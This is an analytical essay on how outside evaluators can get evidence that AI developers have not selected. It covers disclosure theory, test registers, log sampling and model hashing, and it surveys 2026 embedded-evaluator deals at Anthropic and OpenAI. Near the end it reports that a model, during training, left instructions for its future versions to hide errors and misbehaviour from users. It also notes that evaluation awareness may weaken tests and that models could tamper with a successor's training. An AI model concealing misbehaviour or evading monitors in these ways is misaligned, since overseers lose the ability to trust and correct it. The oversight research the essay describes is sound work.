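Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) examines the case in which an applicant may be silent because its result is bad or because it never ran the test. An applicant with no result can't prove that it has none, so the inspector has to give every silent applicant the same estimate. Those with bad results can therefore hide among those with none.

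Let *p* be the probability that the applicant has evidence, and let *t* be the score below which it stays silent. The silent applicants then fall into two groups:

- A share 1 − *p* of all applicants have no evidence. Their average score is 1/2.
- A share *p* × *t* have evidence but hide it. Their scores lie between 0 and *t*, so their average is *t*/2.

The inspector's estimate for a silent applicant is the average over both groups, weighted by their size. An applicant whose score is exactly *t* gains nothing by either choice, so this estimate must equal *t*:

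*t* = [(1 − *p*)/2 + *p* × *t*²/2] / [(1 − *p*) + *p* × *t*]

If half of all applicants have evidence, *t* is about 0.41. The 50 per cent of applicants without evidence have an average score of 0.5, and about 21 per cent of all applicants are hiding results that average 0.21. Together the two groups average 0.41, which matches *t*. An applicant with a score of 0.05 can therefore say nothing and receive an estimate about eight times its actual score.

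| Probability that evidence exists | Applicant hides scores below | Share of silent applicants with something to hide |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 29 per cent |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 68 per cent |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90 per cent |
| 1 | 0 | Nobody gains by hiding |

As evidence becomes more likely to exist, applicants can hide only worse results, and they gain less from hiding them. But hiding does not necessarily become rarer, because more applicants have a result to hide. About 21 per cent of all applicants hide a result when *p* is 0.5, and about 22 per cent when it is 0.9.

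The inspector does better still by finding out which tests a particular applicant has run, perhaps from a register of tests. If the applicant ran a test and won't show the result, the inspector can assume the result was as bad as possible. If the applicant didn't run the test, its silence isn't evidence about the product, and the inspector can ask it to run the test.

Cruise's regulators knew that the cars recorded their surroundings, so for them *p* was close to 1, and they had reason to suspect any recording that ended early. A week after the accident, the DMV asked Cruise for all nine camera views, from a minute before the car hit the woman until the police had the car disabled, which meant the company could not choose which angles to show or where the footage ended.

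AI evaluators are usually in a weaker position. A developer can test a model thousands of times on its own computers without anyone outside noticing. If its report doesn't mention a kind of attack, the evaluator can't tell whether the model resisted it, failed, or was never tested against it.

### What the model leaves out

The calculation assumes that the inspector knows *p* and how scores are distributed. In practice the inspector has to guess both, and an applicant with a good reputation gains from a generous guess. The NRC made such a guess about FirstEnergy when it treated the company as a good performer and inspected its plant less.

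An inspector who always assumes the worst about withheld results will treat some developers unfairly, because a developer may have a legitimate reason to withhold a result. For example, publishing it might show attackers how to defeat a safeguard. One remedy is to let the inspector see such results in private, since keeping them from the public doesn't require keeping them from the inspector.

In the model, applicants either show their evidence or hide it. Real applicants can show part of it, as Cruise did with journalists. An inspector can apply the same reasoning to the missing part, but only after noticing that it is missing. A gap is easier to notice in a recording that stops suddenly than in an average over 10,000 requests, which looks complete.

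The probability that evidence exists is also fixed in the model, but a real applicant can lower it by not looking for evidence. FirstEnergy did this, whatever its motive, when it postponed work that would have given its staff a better view of the nozzles. An inspector who suspects this can't learn much from the applicant's silence and should make approval conditional on running the missing test.

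The model's most important assumption is that applicants can withhold evidence but can't forge it. If they could forge scores freely, they would all claim a 1, and the inspector would learn nothing from their claims. Laws against false statements make forgery risky only if somebody eventually checks. At Davis-Besse, FirstEnergy's false record of cleaning the vessel head did more harm than silence would have done, because a missing record would have given the NRC's inspectors a reason to look at the head.

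## Ways to obtain evidence the applicant has not selected

An applicant can hide a bad test result by acting as if it never ran the test, as long as the inspector can't tell which tests it ran. The simplest remedy is to require the applicant to list its tests before running them.

### A register of tests

Before each test, the developer files an entry with somebody outside the company. The entry gives the exact model version, the questions or method, the number of attempts, the pass mark and the date. Afterwards the developer adds the result, whatever it is, or explains why it abandoned the test. Drug companies similarly enter clinical trials in a public registry before recruiting patients. An AI register could be private, since some entries would help attackers.

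If a developer runs five tests and reports the three that its model passed, the evaluator will see five entries in the register and can ask for the other two results. The register also shows whether the developer lowered the pass mark after seeing the result, or ran a test ten times and reported the best attempt.

The main weakness of a test registry is that the developer can try a test privately and register it only if the model passes. Vague entries are nearly as bad, because an entry such as "safety testing, March" would fit almost any result. Automatic entries are harder to evade, because if the testing software files an entry every time it starts, staff can test in secret only by using other software.

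Secret tests also use computing power. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, recommends "compute accounting", or tracking what a company uses its chips for. This might expose a large undisclosed training run, but a few thousand test questions use so little computing power that they would probably go unnoticed.

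A register would work on large models today, because it only has to record what the developer tests. But it can't reveal a danger that nobody has thought to test for.

### Records the inspector picks

Suppose the developer keeps a record of every conversation that its filter screens, and 1 per cent of the records show a fault. If the evaluator picks 300 records at random, the chance that none shows a fault is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so the evaluator has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one fault.

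If the developer picks the 300 records, there is no such guarantee. Among a million records, 10,000 would show the fault, so the developer could easily find 300 clean ones among the other 990,000. It might do so by accident, for example by sending records from a week when everything worked.

The total number of records hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than the sample. How common the fault is matters a great deal:

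| Share of records with a fault | Random records needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

A small team can read 300 conversations in a few days but not 30,000, so random sampling is a poor way to find rare faults. The team may also miss faults in the conversations it reads. If 1 per cent of conversations are faulty, a random sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. If the team notices only half of the faulty conversations it reads, its chance of finding one falls to 78 per cent.

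The chance of finding a lapse also depends on how the evaluator spreads the sample. Suppose the filter was off for nine days in a year. If the evaluator picks ten days at random and reads records only from those, there is about a 78 per cent chance of missing all nine days. If the evaluator spreads 300 random records evenly over the year's conversations, and use is steady, that chance falls below 1 in 1,000.

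A sample of all records may contain too few from the group that matters most. If only 5 per cent of requests are in less common languages, a sample of 300 will include about 15 of them. Even if the model fails on 8 per cent of such requests, the chance that those 15 will show no failure is more than 1 in 4. An evaluator worried about these languages should draw a separate sample of 300 from them.

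These calculations all assume that the evaluator samples from a complete list. A sample of Anthropic's filter records, for example, would have missed the contractor platforms where the filters weren't running. To check for missing records, the evaluator can compare the number of records with an independent count, such as the number of requests the developer billed to customers. The developer should also hand over the list before the evaluator chooses the sample, so that nobody can remove a record once they know it was chosen.

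Random sampling already works on large AI models if the developer keeps records. The main obstacle is privacy, since the records are people's conversations. Software can remove names and addresses, and the evaluator can read the rest on the developer's premises without taking copies.

### Original records and private interviews

A developer might report in a summary that its filter ran 99.9 per cent of the time. The filter's log would show when it was off and what people were asking the model at those times. An evaluator with direct access to the log can check suspicious dates without telling the developer which ones they are. But an original record can also be false, as the cleaning record at Davis-Besse was, so inspectors sometimes have to look at the equipment too.

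Staff can also alter a log after the event. Software can make this detectable by adding to each entry a code computed from the entry before it. If somebody changes an old entry, the codes after it no longer match. The evaluator keeps a copy of the latest code, so staff can't recompute the whole chain without being detected. This method can reveal later changes, but it can't show that the entries were true when written or that the system recorded everything.

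Engineers may know things that were never recorded, such as why the company dropped a test or that reviewers approve alerts without reading them. Many Cruise employees knew that the company's car had dragged a pedestrian, but officials met the people the company sent.

Inspectors should choose whom to interview. Suppose a company has 1,000 staff and 100 of them know about a problem. An inspector who interviews 20 people at random has about an 88 per cent chance of meeting at least one who knows. If only half of those who know would mention it, the chance of hearing about it is about 64 per cent.

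People are more likely to speak to an inspector if no manager or company lawyer is in the room and the inspector doesn't reveal who said what. The company should agree in writing that its confidentiality agreements don't cover these conversations and that it won't punish anyone for taking part. Interviewing many people also helps, because the company then can't easily guess who raised a problem. If only two engineers knew about the problem, though, the inspector can't offer them much anonymity.

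Brundage and colleagues also recommend protected channels for staff to report concerns, and rewards for those who do. A reward may attract false reports, and even an honest employee can misremember, so the inspector should look for records that confirm what people say. A lack of reports is weak evidence that nothing is wrong, because many employees own shares in their company and some may sincerely believe that a fault is too minor to mention.

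Interviews and access to logs need no new technology, only the developer's consent or a law that compels it.

### Proof that the tested model is the one in use

An evaluator who has tested one checkpoint needs to know that customers are using the same one. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file, can help. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing even one of a model's billions of weights gives a completely different one. The evaluator records the hash of the tested checkpoint and later compares it with the hash of the model in use.

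Computing a hash is easy even for the largest models, but the developer could run one model and send the evaluator the hash of another.

Hardware attestation is meant to prevent this. A chip computes a hash of what it has loaded and signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The evaluator can check the signature without relying on the developer, but has to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has tampered with the chip.

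This is hard to do for a large commercial service. The developer may run the model on thousands of chips in several data centres, and a signature from one chip doesn't show what the others are running. The developer may also compress the model to make it cheaper to run, which changes the hash, so the evaluator would have to test the compressed version.

Brundage and colleagues reserve hardware attestation for the most demanding kind of audit, which they considered infeasible in January 2026. They describe a trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute that used secure enclaves, sealed-off areas inside Nvidia chips, to protect both sides' secrets during an evaluation. The trial covered only small systems not in commercial use.

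Comparing the two models' answers, as in the closure test, is more practical. Brundage and colleagues call the pattern in a model's answers a statistical signature. They expected auditors to be able to use such signatures by about mid-2026. A developer could cheat by recognising the evaluator's account and sending the evaluator's questions to the tested model, so the evaluator should ask some questions through ordinary customer accounts.

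Even when the weights match, the model may behave differently if the developer has changed its settings or filter. The evaluator should therefore hash these too, and require the developer to report any changes to them.

### Who chooses and pays the inspector

All of these methods depend on an inspector who wants to find faults. An inspector who relies on the applicant for future contracts has a reason not to search thoroughly.

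In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested whether changing who chooses and pays the auditor would make audits more honest. They worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the most polluting factories have to submit a yearly emissions audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The average price was about 24,000 rupees, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

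The researchers divided 473 factories at random into two groups of nearly equal size. For two years, one group kept the ordinary system and the other had a reformed one.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory, about 24,000 rupees | A central fund, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | A second team repeated 20 per cent of the readings, unannounced |
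| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees |
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29 per cent | About 5 per cent |

The second teams came from engineering colleges that could not compete for these factories' business. They typically visited within two weeks of the auditor and measured the same pollutants in the same places.

Ordinary auditors often reported figures just below the limit, perhaps because a very low figure would have looked suspicious. For soot and dust from boilers, 73 per cent of their readings were between three quarters of the limit and the limit. The reform greatly reduced false reporting but did not end it. Under the reformed system, 39 per cent of auditors' readings were in that range, compared with 14 per cent of the second teams' readings at the same factories.

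Some audit firms worked in both groups at once and reported more honestly under the reformed system. This suggests that the reform changed how auditors behaved, rather than just attracting more honest ones.

Factories in the reformed group also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audit. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts. They also faced the harshest penalties, which the regulator reserved for readings far above the limit.

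Duflo and colleagues introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. There is some evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. The changes also reinforce one another. For example, a factory can still bribe an auditor it didn't choose, but the auditor takes a bigger risk if somebody may repeat the readings.

The researchers warn that their findings may not apply to other industries. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms to assign, but few organisations can test the most capable AI models. AI evaluators may also disagree about what counts as a dangerous answer, while two laboratories measuring the same chimney can expect similar figures. Still, a second evaluator could easily repeat a fifth of the automated tests. The White House accord lets each company hire its own external auditor, the same arrangement that produced the false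 readings in Gujarat.

### The sinking of the Erika

Inspectors may also take more care if they have to pay for the harm that follows a careless certificate. French courts imposed that kind of liability after the tanker *Erika* broke in two off Brittany in December 1999 and its heavy fuel oil polluted several hundred kilometres of coast.

The Erika was 24 years old, and the Italian classification society RINA had certified it since 1998. The *Report of the Enquiry into the Sinking of the Erika*, by CPEM, the French commission that investigates accidents at sea, describes RINA's last survey, which ended on 24 November 1999. The surveyor found that the beams supporting the deck had thinned in two ballast tanks, which hold seawater to keep the ship stable, but he didn't measure by how much.

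RINA let the ship continue on condition that its owners carried out this work:

- inspect the deck beams in the two tanks again and measure their thickness
- take new measurements in the tank at the bow and make any repairs needed
- repair the top of a corroded ladder

According to CPEM, the deck beams were due for measurement before January 2000. The Motorship's *Erika loss raises questions* puts the deadline at two months after the survey. The ship sank 18 days after the survey, before either deadline, and nobody had taken the measurements. A contractor had apparently come aboard at Cartagena, the next port, but put off the work because some equipment was missing. No contractor came at the following two ports.

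The condition had a deadline, but CPEM mentions no interim mitigation. RINA could have limited the cargo or kept the ship out of winter storms until somebody had measured the steel. Instead, RINA restored the ship's full carrying capacity of 37,283 tonnes, The Motorship reported. The owner had earlier asked for a lower limit of 29,990 tonnes because of access restrictions, not the corrosion. The ship's last cargo, at 30,884 tonnes, would have exceeded that limit. As at Davis-Besse, the inspector had deferred the work that would have shown how serious the defect was.

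Oil companies also inspected the ship seven times in its last year or so, but CPEM found that none of them examined the ballast tanks. Their reports repeated what the ship's captains had said about the tanks. Port officials didn't examine the internal structure thoroughly either, because it is hard to enter the tanks while a ship is loading or unloading. A long list of inspections can therefore be misleading if none of them covered the part that matters.

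The owners paid RINA, much as factories in Gujarat paid their auditors. Even so, in February 1998 RINA's surveyor found the ship unacceptable without major repairs, and a shipyard later replaced more than 100 tonnes of steel.

After its own investigation, RINA blamed an initial crack that people had misjudged and mishandled, according to MarineLink's *RINA Report Deflects Sole Blame In Ship's Loss*. RINA also argued that it had substantially followed the applicable rules and that the owners and managers were responsible for maintenance (MarineLink). Experts appointed by the French courts concluded instead that severe corrosion in the ballast tanks had caused the structure to collapse, and that RINA should have been able to detect the corrosion in its 1999 surveys, according to ITIC, an insurer of shipping professionals.

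The case ended in September 2012 with a judgment of France's highest court, the Cour de cassation (2012). The Paris Court of Appeal had fined RINA €375,000 for pollution. The higher court changed the ruling on whether the oil company Total had to pay damages but left RINA's conviction in place, according to the summary in the CML CMI Database. RINA was also jointly and severally liable for the damage, so a victim could claim the whole sum from RINA even though others were at fault too.

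That liability is a stronger deterrent than the fine, because the damage from one bad certificate can far exceed the fee for the survey. But the courts took almost 13 years, and an inspector under pressure to approve a ship today may not worry much about a judgment years away. Liability can also make inspectors overcautious, or lead them to write certificates that cover almost nothing. A small AI evaluator could not pay for a disaster, so it would need insurance, and the insurer might insist on proper checks.

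### How much an audit assumes

An audit's conclusion is only as reliable as the information the auditor took on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show readers of an audit how much the auditor accepted without checking.

| Level | What the auditor assumes | What the auditor can see | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | The company's statements are largely true. | Several versions of the model, with safeguards on or off, and a few internal documents | Achievable already |
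| 2, moderate | The company isn't actively deceiving the auditor, and the samples are representative. | Some of the system's inner workings, samples of training and test logs, full safety cases, and staff in several departments | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| 3, high | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent. | All models, their weights and training data, and any process or decision | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
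| 4, very high | Almost nothing. The company may be trying hard to cheat. | Everything above, plus the hardware, with inspections at short notice | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

A Level 1 audit usually lasts a few weeks. In that time, the auditor might conclude that the model showed no ability to help with new kinds of cyberattack, but would probably not discover a second model the company hadn't mentioned. At Level 2, the auditor spends months repeating some of the company's tests and checking whether staff follow written procedures. This can reveal carelessness and hand-picked results, but not a long, deliberate effort to hide something.

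Level 3 requires continuous oversight for several years and auditors who are paid by someone other than the company. Level 4 adds separate audit teams that check each other's work. Brundage and colleagues suggest that Level 4 might one day be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

The paper recommends Level 1 as a minimum for developers of the most capable models and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the few leading companies. Its dates for the two highest levels are very rough and depended on large investments beginning soon. Several of its authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain from more demand for audits. Not every author endorses every claim.

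An evaluator can check a single condition without auditing the whole company at Level 3. It could combine a Level 2 audit with stricter methods for the relevant safeguard, such as a continuous log of the filter and tests at unpredictable times.

### Costs, trade secrets and security

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a Level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a Level 2 audit $1 million or more. The higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. A product that earns $20 million a month would pay for a $1 million audit in a day and a half, so cost is a poor excuse for the largest developers to avoid one. Time is a bigger problem, because a developer may update its model several times during an audit that takes months.

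Developers have a better case when they object that deep access puts secrets at risk. A competitor could save years of work by stealing a model's weights, and a criminal could run them without safeguards. An auditor who works for several developers might carry ideas from one to another, even unintentionally. Privacy law may protect some training data, and export controls may prevent foreign staff from seeing certain information.

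Most of these risks arise when information leaves the developer's control, and auditors can do much of their work without taking it away. They can work on the developer's premises or on computers that it supplies and monitors. Companies already do something similar during mergers, when a small "clean team" reads confidential files but takes no part in decisions where the information could create a conflict of interest. The developer can also divide the work so that no auditor sees every secret.

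Testing arrangements must protect the auditor's tests as well as the developer's secrets. If the developer can watch the tests run on its own computers, it can learn the questions and train the next model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend a secure testing environment in which the auditor can't take out the developer's secrets and the developer can't observe or influence the tests.

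The security objection applies mainly to weights, training data and details of how to defeat safeguards. It is a weak reason to refuse a register of tests or private interviews about whether staff follow the company's procedures. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should draw an adverse conclusion if a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors do, and that there should be a fair process for settling disputes. A developer with a real secret to protect can offer another way to check the same fact, such as letting one auditor read the file on its premises.

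## The access AI companies gave outside evaluators in 2026

Until autumn 2026, outside evaluators assessing an AI model's risk usually started from an argument its developer had written. METR did this when it reviewed two of Anthropic's sabotage risk reports, in which the company argued that its models were very unlikely to help cause a catastrophe by deliberately acting against the people in charge of them.

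METR saw more of Anthropic's evidence than the public did. For the first review, in October 2025, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and a draft critique by an internal team. Anthropic also answered written questions and let METR interview key employees. METR tried to indicate where its conclusions relied on this private evidence. In the second review, METR (2026) summarised Anthropic's case and the redactions for the public version in March 2026. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, a later review in the same form, records that METR had read five passages that Anthropic removed from the public report.

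In March, METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how sensitive the company's alignment tests were. It thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the tests, and it knew they had missed some minor misbehaviour, so there could be more that nobody had found. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, though not negligible.

A reviewer in this position can find weak steps in the developer's argument, but the developer has already decided which dangers to discuss and what evidence to offer. METR has therefore said that outsiders should also do their own assessments, which might consider different threats and use different methods. It also warned that its review practices would not hold up against a developer that tried to game them.

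Outsiders could also test a model, but usually only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why such tests are not enough. First, a misaligned model could do harm inside the company long before release, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Second, many risks depend on the company's controls as much as on the model, such as whether its monitors cover every place where the model runs. Third, the model may realise it is being tested. Apollo argues that no test of a final checkpoint could have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

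OpenAI had already given outside evaluators internal access on a small scale. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine its monitoring system. Their review found the weaknesses whose patches nobody outside OpenAI had verified. CNA reported that the two could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them, and their computers never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators had no right to disclose that it had done so. Readers therefore couldn't tell whether OpenAI had removed anything, or how worrying any removed findings were.

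Wide access is of limited use if evaluators don't have time to read what they are given, which was a problem in the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers had six days on site over three visits. There was so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers.

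### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, and in September OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match him. Anthropic announced its arrangement first. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, explains that the company can't make all its safety evidence public because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. The company's solution is to show the evidence to evaluators, who tell the public what they conclude and why.

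Anthropic plans three tiers of access, which CNA describes in a Reuters report:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More information | Without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can challenge in public |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 |

Only METR is in the third tier. Six of its staff have company computers, office space and access to internal systems, roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic's employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and details of how the company designs its models.

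Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents or practices. Anthropic can require redactions, but only in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

These terms seem to have resulted from hard bargaining. Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

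SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access afterwards. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. It also acknowledges there is no settled way to pay for independent evaluation.

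Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The access is similar, but a bank examiner works for a public authority that can order the bank to change what it does, while METR is a nonprofit that Anthropic invited in and that can only publish what it finds.

### What redaction does to a finding

On 5 November, METR published a different study of Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR chose the question itself, analysed about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed staff. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that this work began well before the embedded arrangement and is separate from it, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development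 Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that AI itself was a large part of the reason. METR published this conclusion even though Anthropic had the power to make redactions. The result was awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive had just called for a slower pace. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month.

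For this study, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, whereas its October arrangement allowed redactions only in narrow categories. METR reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speedup could show rivals how to achieve it.

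That reason is plausible here, because an explanation of what makes AI research faster is useful to anyone who wants to speed it up. It would be less convincing for a finding that a filter had stopped working or a deadline had passed, since a competitor gains little from knowing that.

METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and it could disclose whether its findings depended significantly on redacted material. In the disclosure model described earlier, an applicant benefits from silence only if the audience can't tell whether it has anything to hide. A redaction that the evaluator announces removes that doubt. Readers still have to trust METR's reading of the hidden evidence, and METR said much of it had several plausible interpretations.

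### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations. The commentator thezvi quotes the announcement at length. Each organisation has its own subject.

Apollo Research will send six people to OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the measures that keep them or their successors under human control. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions: whether training encourages such subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's own staff use the models, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal it. OpenAI has a specific reason to ask because it had found that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and misbehaviour from users, as UA.News reports in *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers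 to assess AI safety*.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from the run, and will set its own priorities within it. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment. METR may also study OpenAI's monitoring, but the two have yet to agree on the scope.

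**Transluce**, an AI research lab, has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on its models late in training. A follow-up of about eight weeks is planned for early 2027 and would include information on how test results influence decisions to release a model.

**Goodfire** specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. OpenAI says the findings are mainly for its own researchers. Goodfire will also publish some of them.

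The work is therefore closer to four research projects than to a general inspection, though some of the access is deep. UA.News reports that Apollo will get relevant code and training data, the models' written reasoning and the rewards they received in training, and will be able to question intermediate checkpoints. Evaluators need more than the finished model to discover which behaviour its training rewarded.

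Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is the most detailed one made public. OpenAI can withhold information if providing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unflattering. The three permitted grounds are reasonable but broad, and OpenAI decides when they apply.

OpenAI also selects the employees whom Apollo may interview. Apollo can suggest names, and OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't yet on the approved list. But if someone outside the list approaches an assessor, the assessor must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer outside the list therefore couldn't discuss a late fix with an assessor in any depth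 without OpenAI being involved.

In the earlier example, an inspector who interviewed 20 randomly chosen employees would probably have met somebody who knew about the problem. If the company had chosen the 20, the inspector might have had no chance of meeting such a person, even if everyone interviewed answered honestly.

Apollo will publish two reports, which may include questions it could not answer. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it cannot request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

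A stricter rule covers anything Apollo learns from OpenAI staff. Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from careless or mistaken remarks by employees, and a good inspector would look for supporting records anyway. But the relevant record may be one that Apollo isn't allowed to see, and the public might then learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

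Transluce has a tighter limit, according to thezvi. It can't share results with the public about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

### The arrangements side by side

The table compares Anthropic's third tier with Apollo's agreement, because Apollo has the largest announced team and the most detailed terms at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal systems, much as for Anthropic's own risk assessors, apart from customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Code, data, checkpoints and training records relevant to four agreed questions, for agreed models and periods |
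| Staff contact | Employees may talk to METR as they would to a colleague | Employees whom OpenAI has approved |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo publishes its own conclusions, but information from staff needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
| Redaction | Narrow categories defined in advance, and METR can say whether it agrees | Confidential information, including supporting evidence, and Apollo can explain the effect |
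| Payment | METR accepts no fee, but AI companies have given it access and free use of their models | OpenAI supplies tools and computing power |
| Power to delay a release | None announced | None announced |
| Power to verify a fix | No formal role announced, though METR's access might let it check | No formal role announced, and Apollo could check only what falls within its four questions |

The terms thezvi quotes from OpenAI's agreements cover tools and computing power, but not whether any of the four receives a fee. METR relies on donations, according to Scripps News. Free access to AI models is still valuable to METR for its research and evaluations, and a company that disliked a report could stop providing that access.

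Both companies also choose their evaluators, as the factories in Gujarat chose their auditors. Funding an auditor through donations solves only part of this problem. Even though METR has no fee to lose by criticising Anthropic, it could lose the access that makes its criticism useful.

### What evaluators had asked for

In September, before either company had announced terms, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and staff of METR, SecureBio and Transluce. All signed in a personal capacity. Several work for evaluators, so they had an interest in better terms, but they also know from experience what an evaluator needs to see.

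Their letter sets out five conditions.

The first is independence. An AI company should not own the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make payment depend on its findings. METR seems to meet this standard. Whether Accenture does would depend on how much other business it has with the AI company, since Accenture helps companies and governments deploy AI. Goodfire is a harder case because its main audience is the company it assesses. According to thezvi, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an evaluator that might later sell itself to the company it assesses has a reason to stay on good terms with that company.

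The second condition is having several evaluators with different expertise. OpenAI does better here, with four organisations in the top tier to Anthropic's one. But evaluators can check one another's work only where their subjects overlap, and OpenAI's four mostly examine different things.

The third is transparency. The signatories accept redactions that protect intellectual property, security or privacy, if the process has a time limit. They also want evaluators to have prompt, unfiltered contact with a company's board. Such contact would help a great deal when a company misses a deadline, because directors can order managers to act. Neither CNA's account of Anthropic's terms nor the OpenAI terms that thezvi quotes include this right.

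The fourth condition is protection from retaliation, so that evaluators do not have to fear a lawsuit or the loss of their funding for an unflattering result. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers closely involved in METR's report on Hugging Face, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during outside safety work. They were employees, so this is not a direct example of retaliation against an evaluator, and the company may have had good grounds. But thezvi points out that the dismissals could make other employees reluctant to talk to outsiders.

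The last condition is access equal to that of a senior employee who does similar work, including candid one-to-one conversations. It allows exceptions only for sensitive data about customers and other third parties. Anthropic comes close to meeting this condition, though it also excludes privileged legal information and model architecture, while OpenAI's terms fall well short of it.

Apollo's published standard is stricter still. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that Apollo considers an assessment truly independent only if evaluators have the same access as employees. Apollo says they should have all the relevant data, logs and documents, even if the developer is trying to conceal something unfavourable. Training data and test logs can show, for example, whether a company trained a model specifically to do well on a test of whether it resists shutdown.

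By that standard, Apollo's own agreement is inadequate, because a developer that chooses the records and the interviewees could hide a lot. Apollo called the agreement an ambitious first step towards broader rights. It also insisted on "meta-transparency", the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, as an essential part of the deal. This right lets readers judge how far to trust the final reports and gives OpenAI some reason not to be too restrictive, but it doesn't help Apollo find anything.

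### The dispute over employee-like access

Critics of OpenAI's agreements compare them with Altman's September promise that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Engineers often discuss a problem on Slack before anyone writes a report about it.

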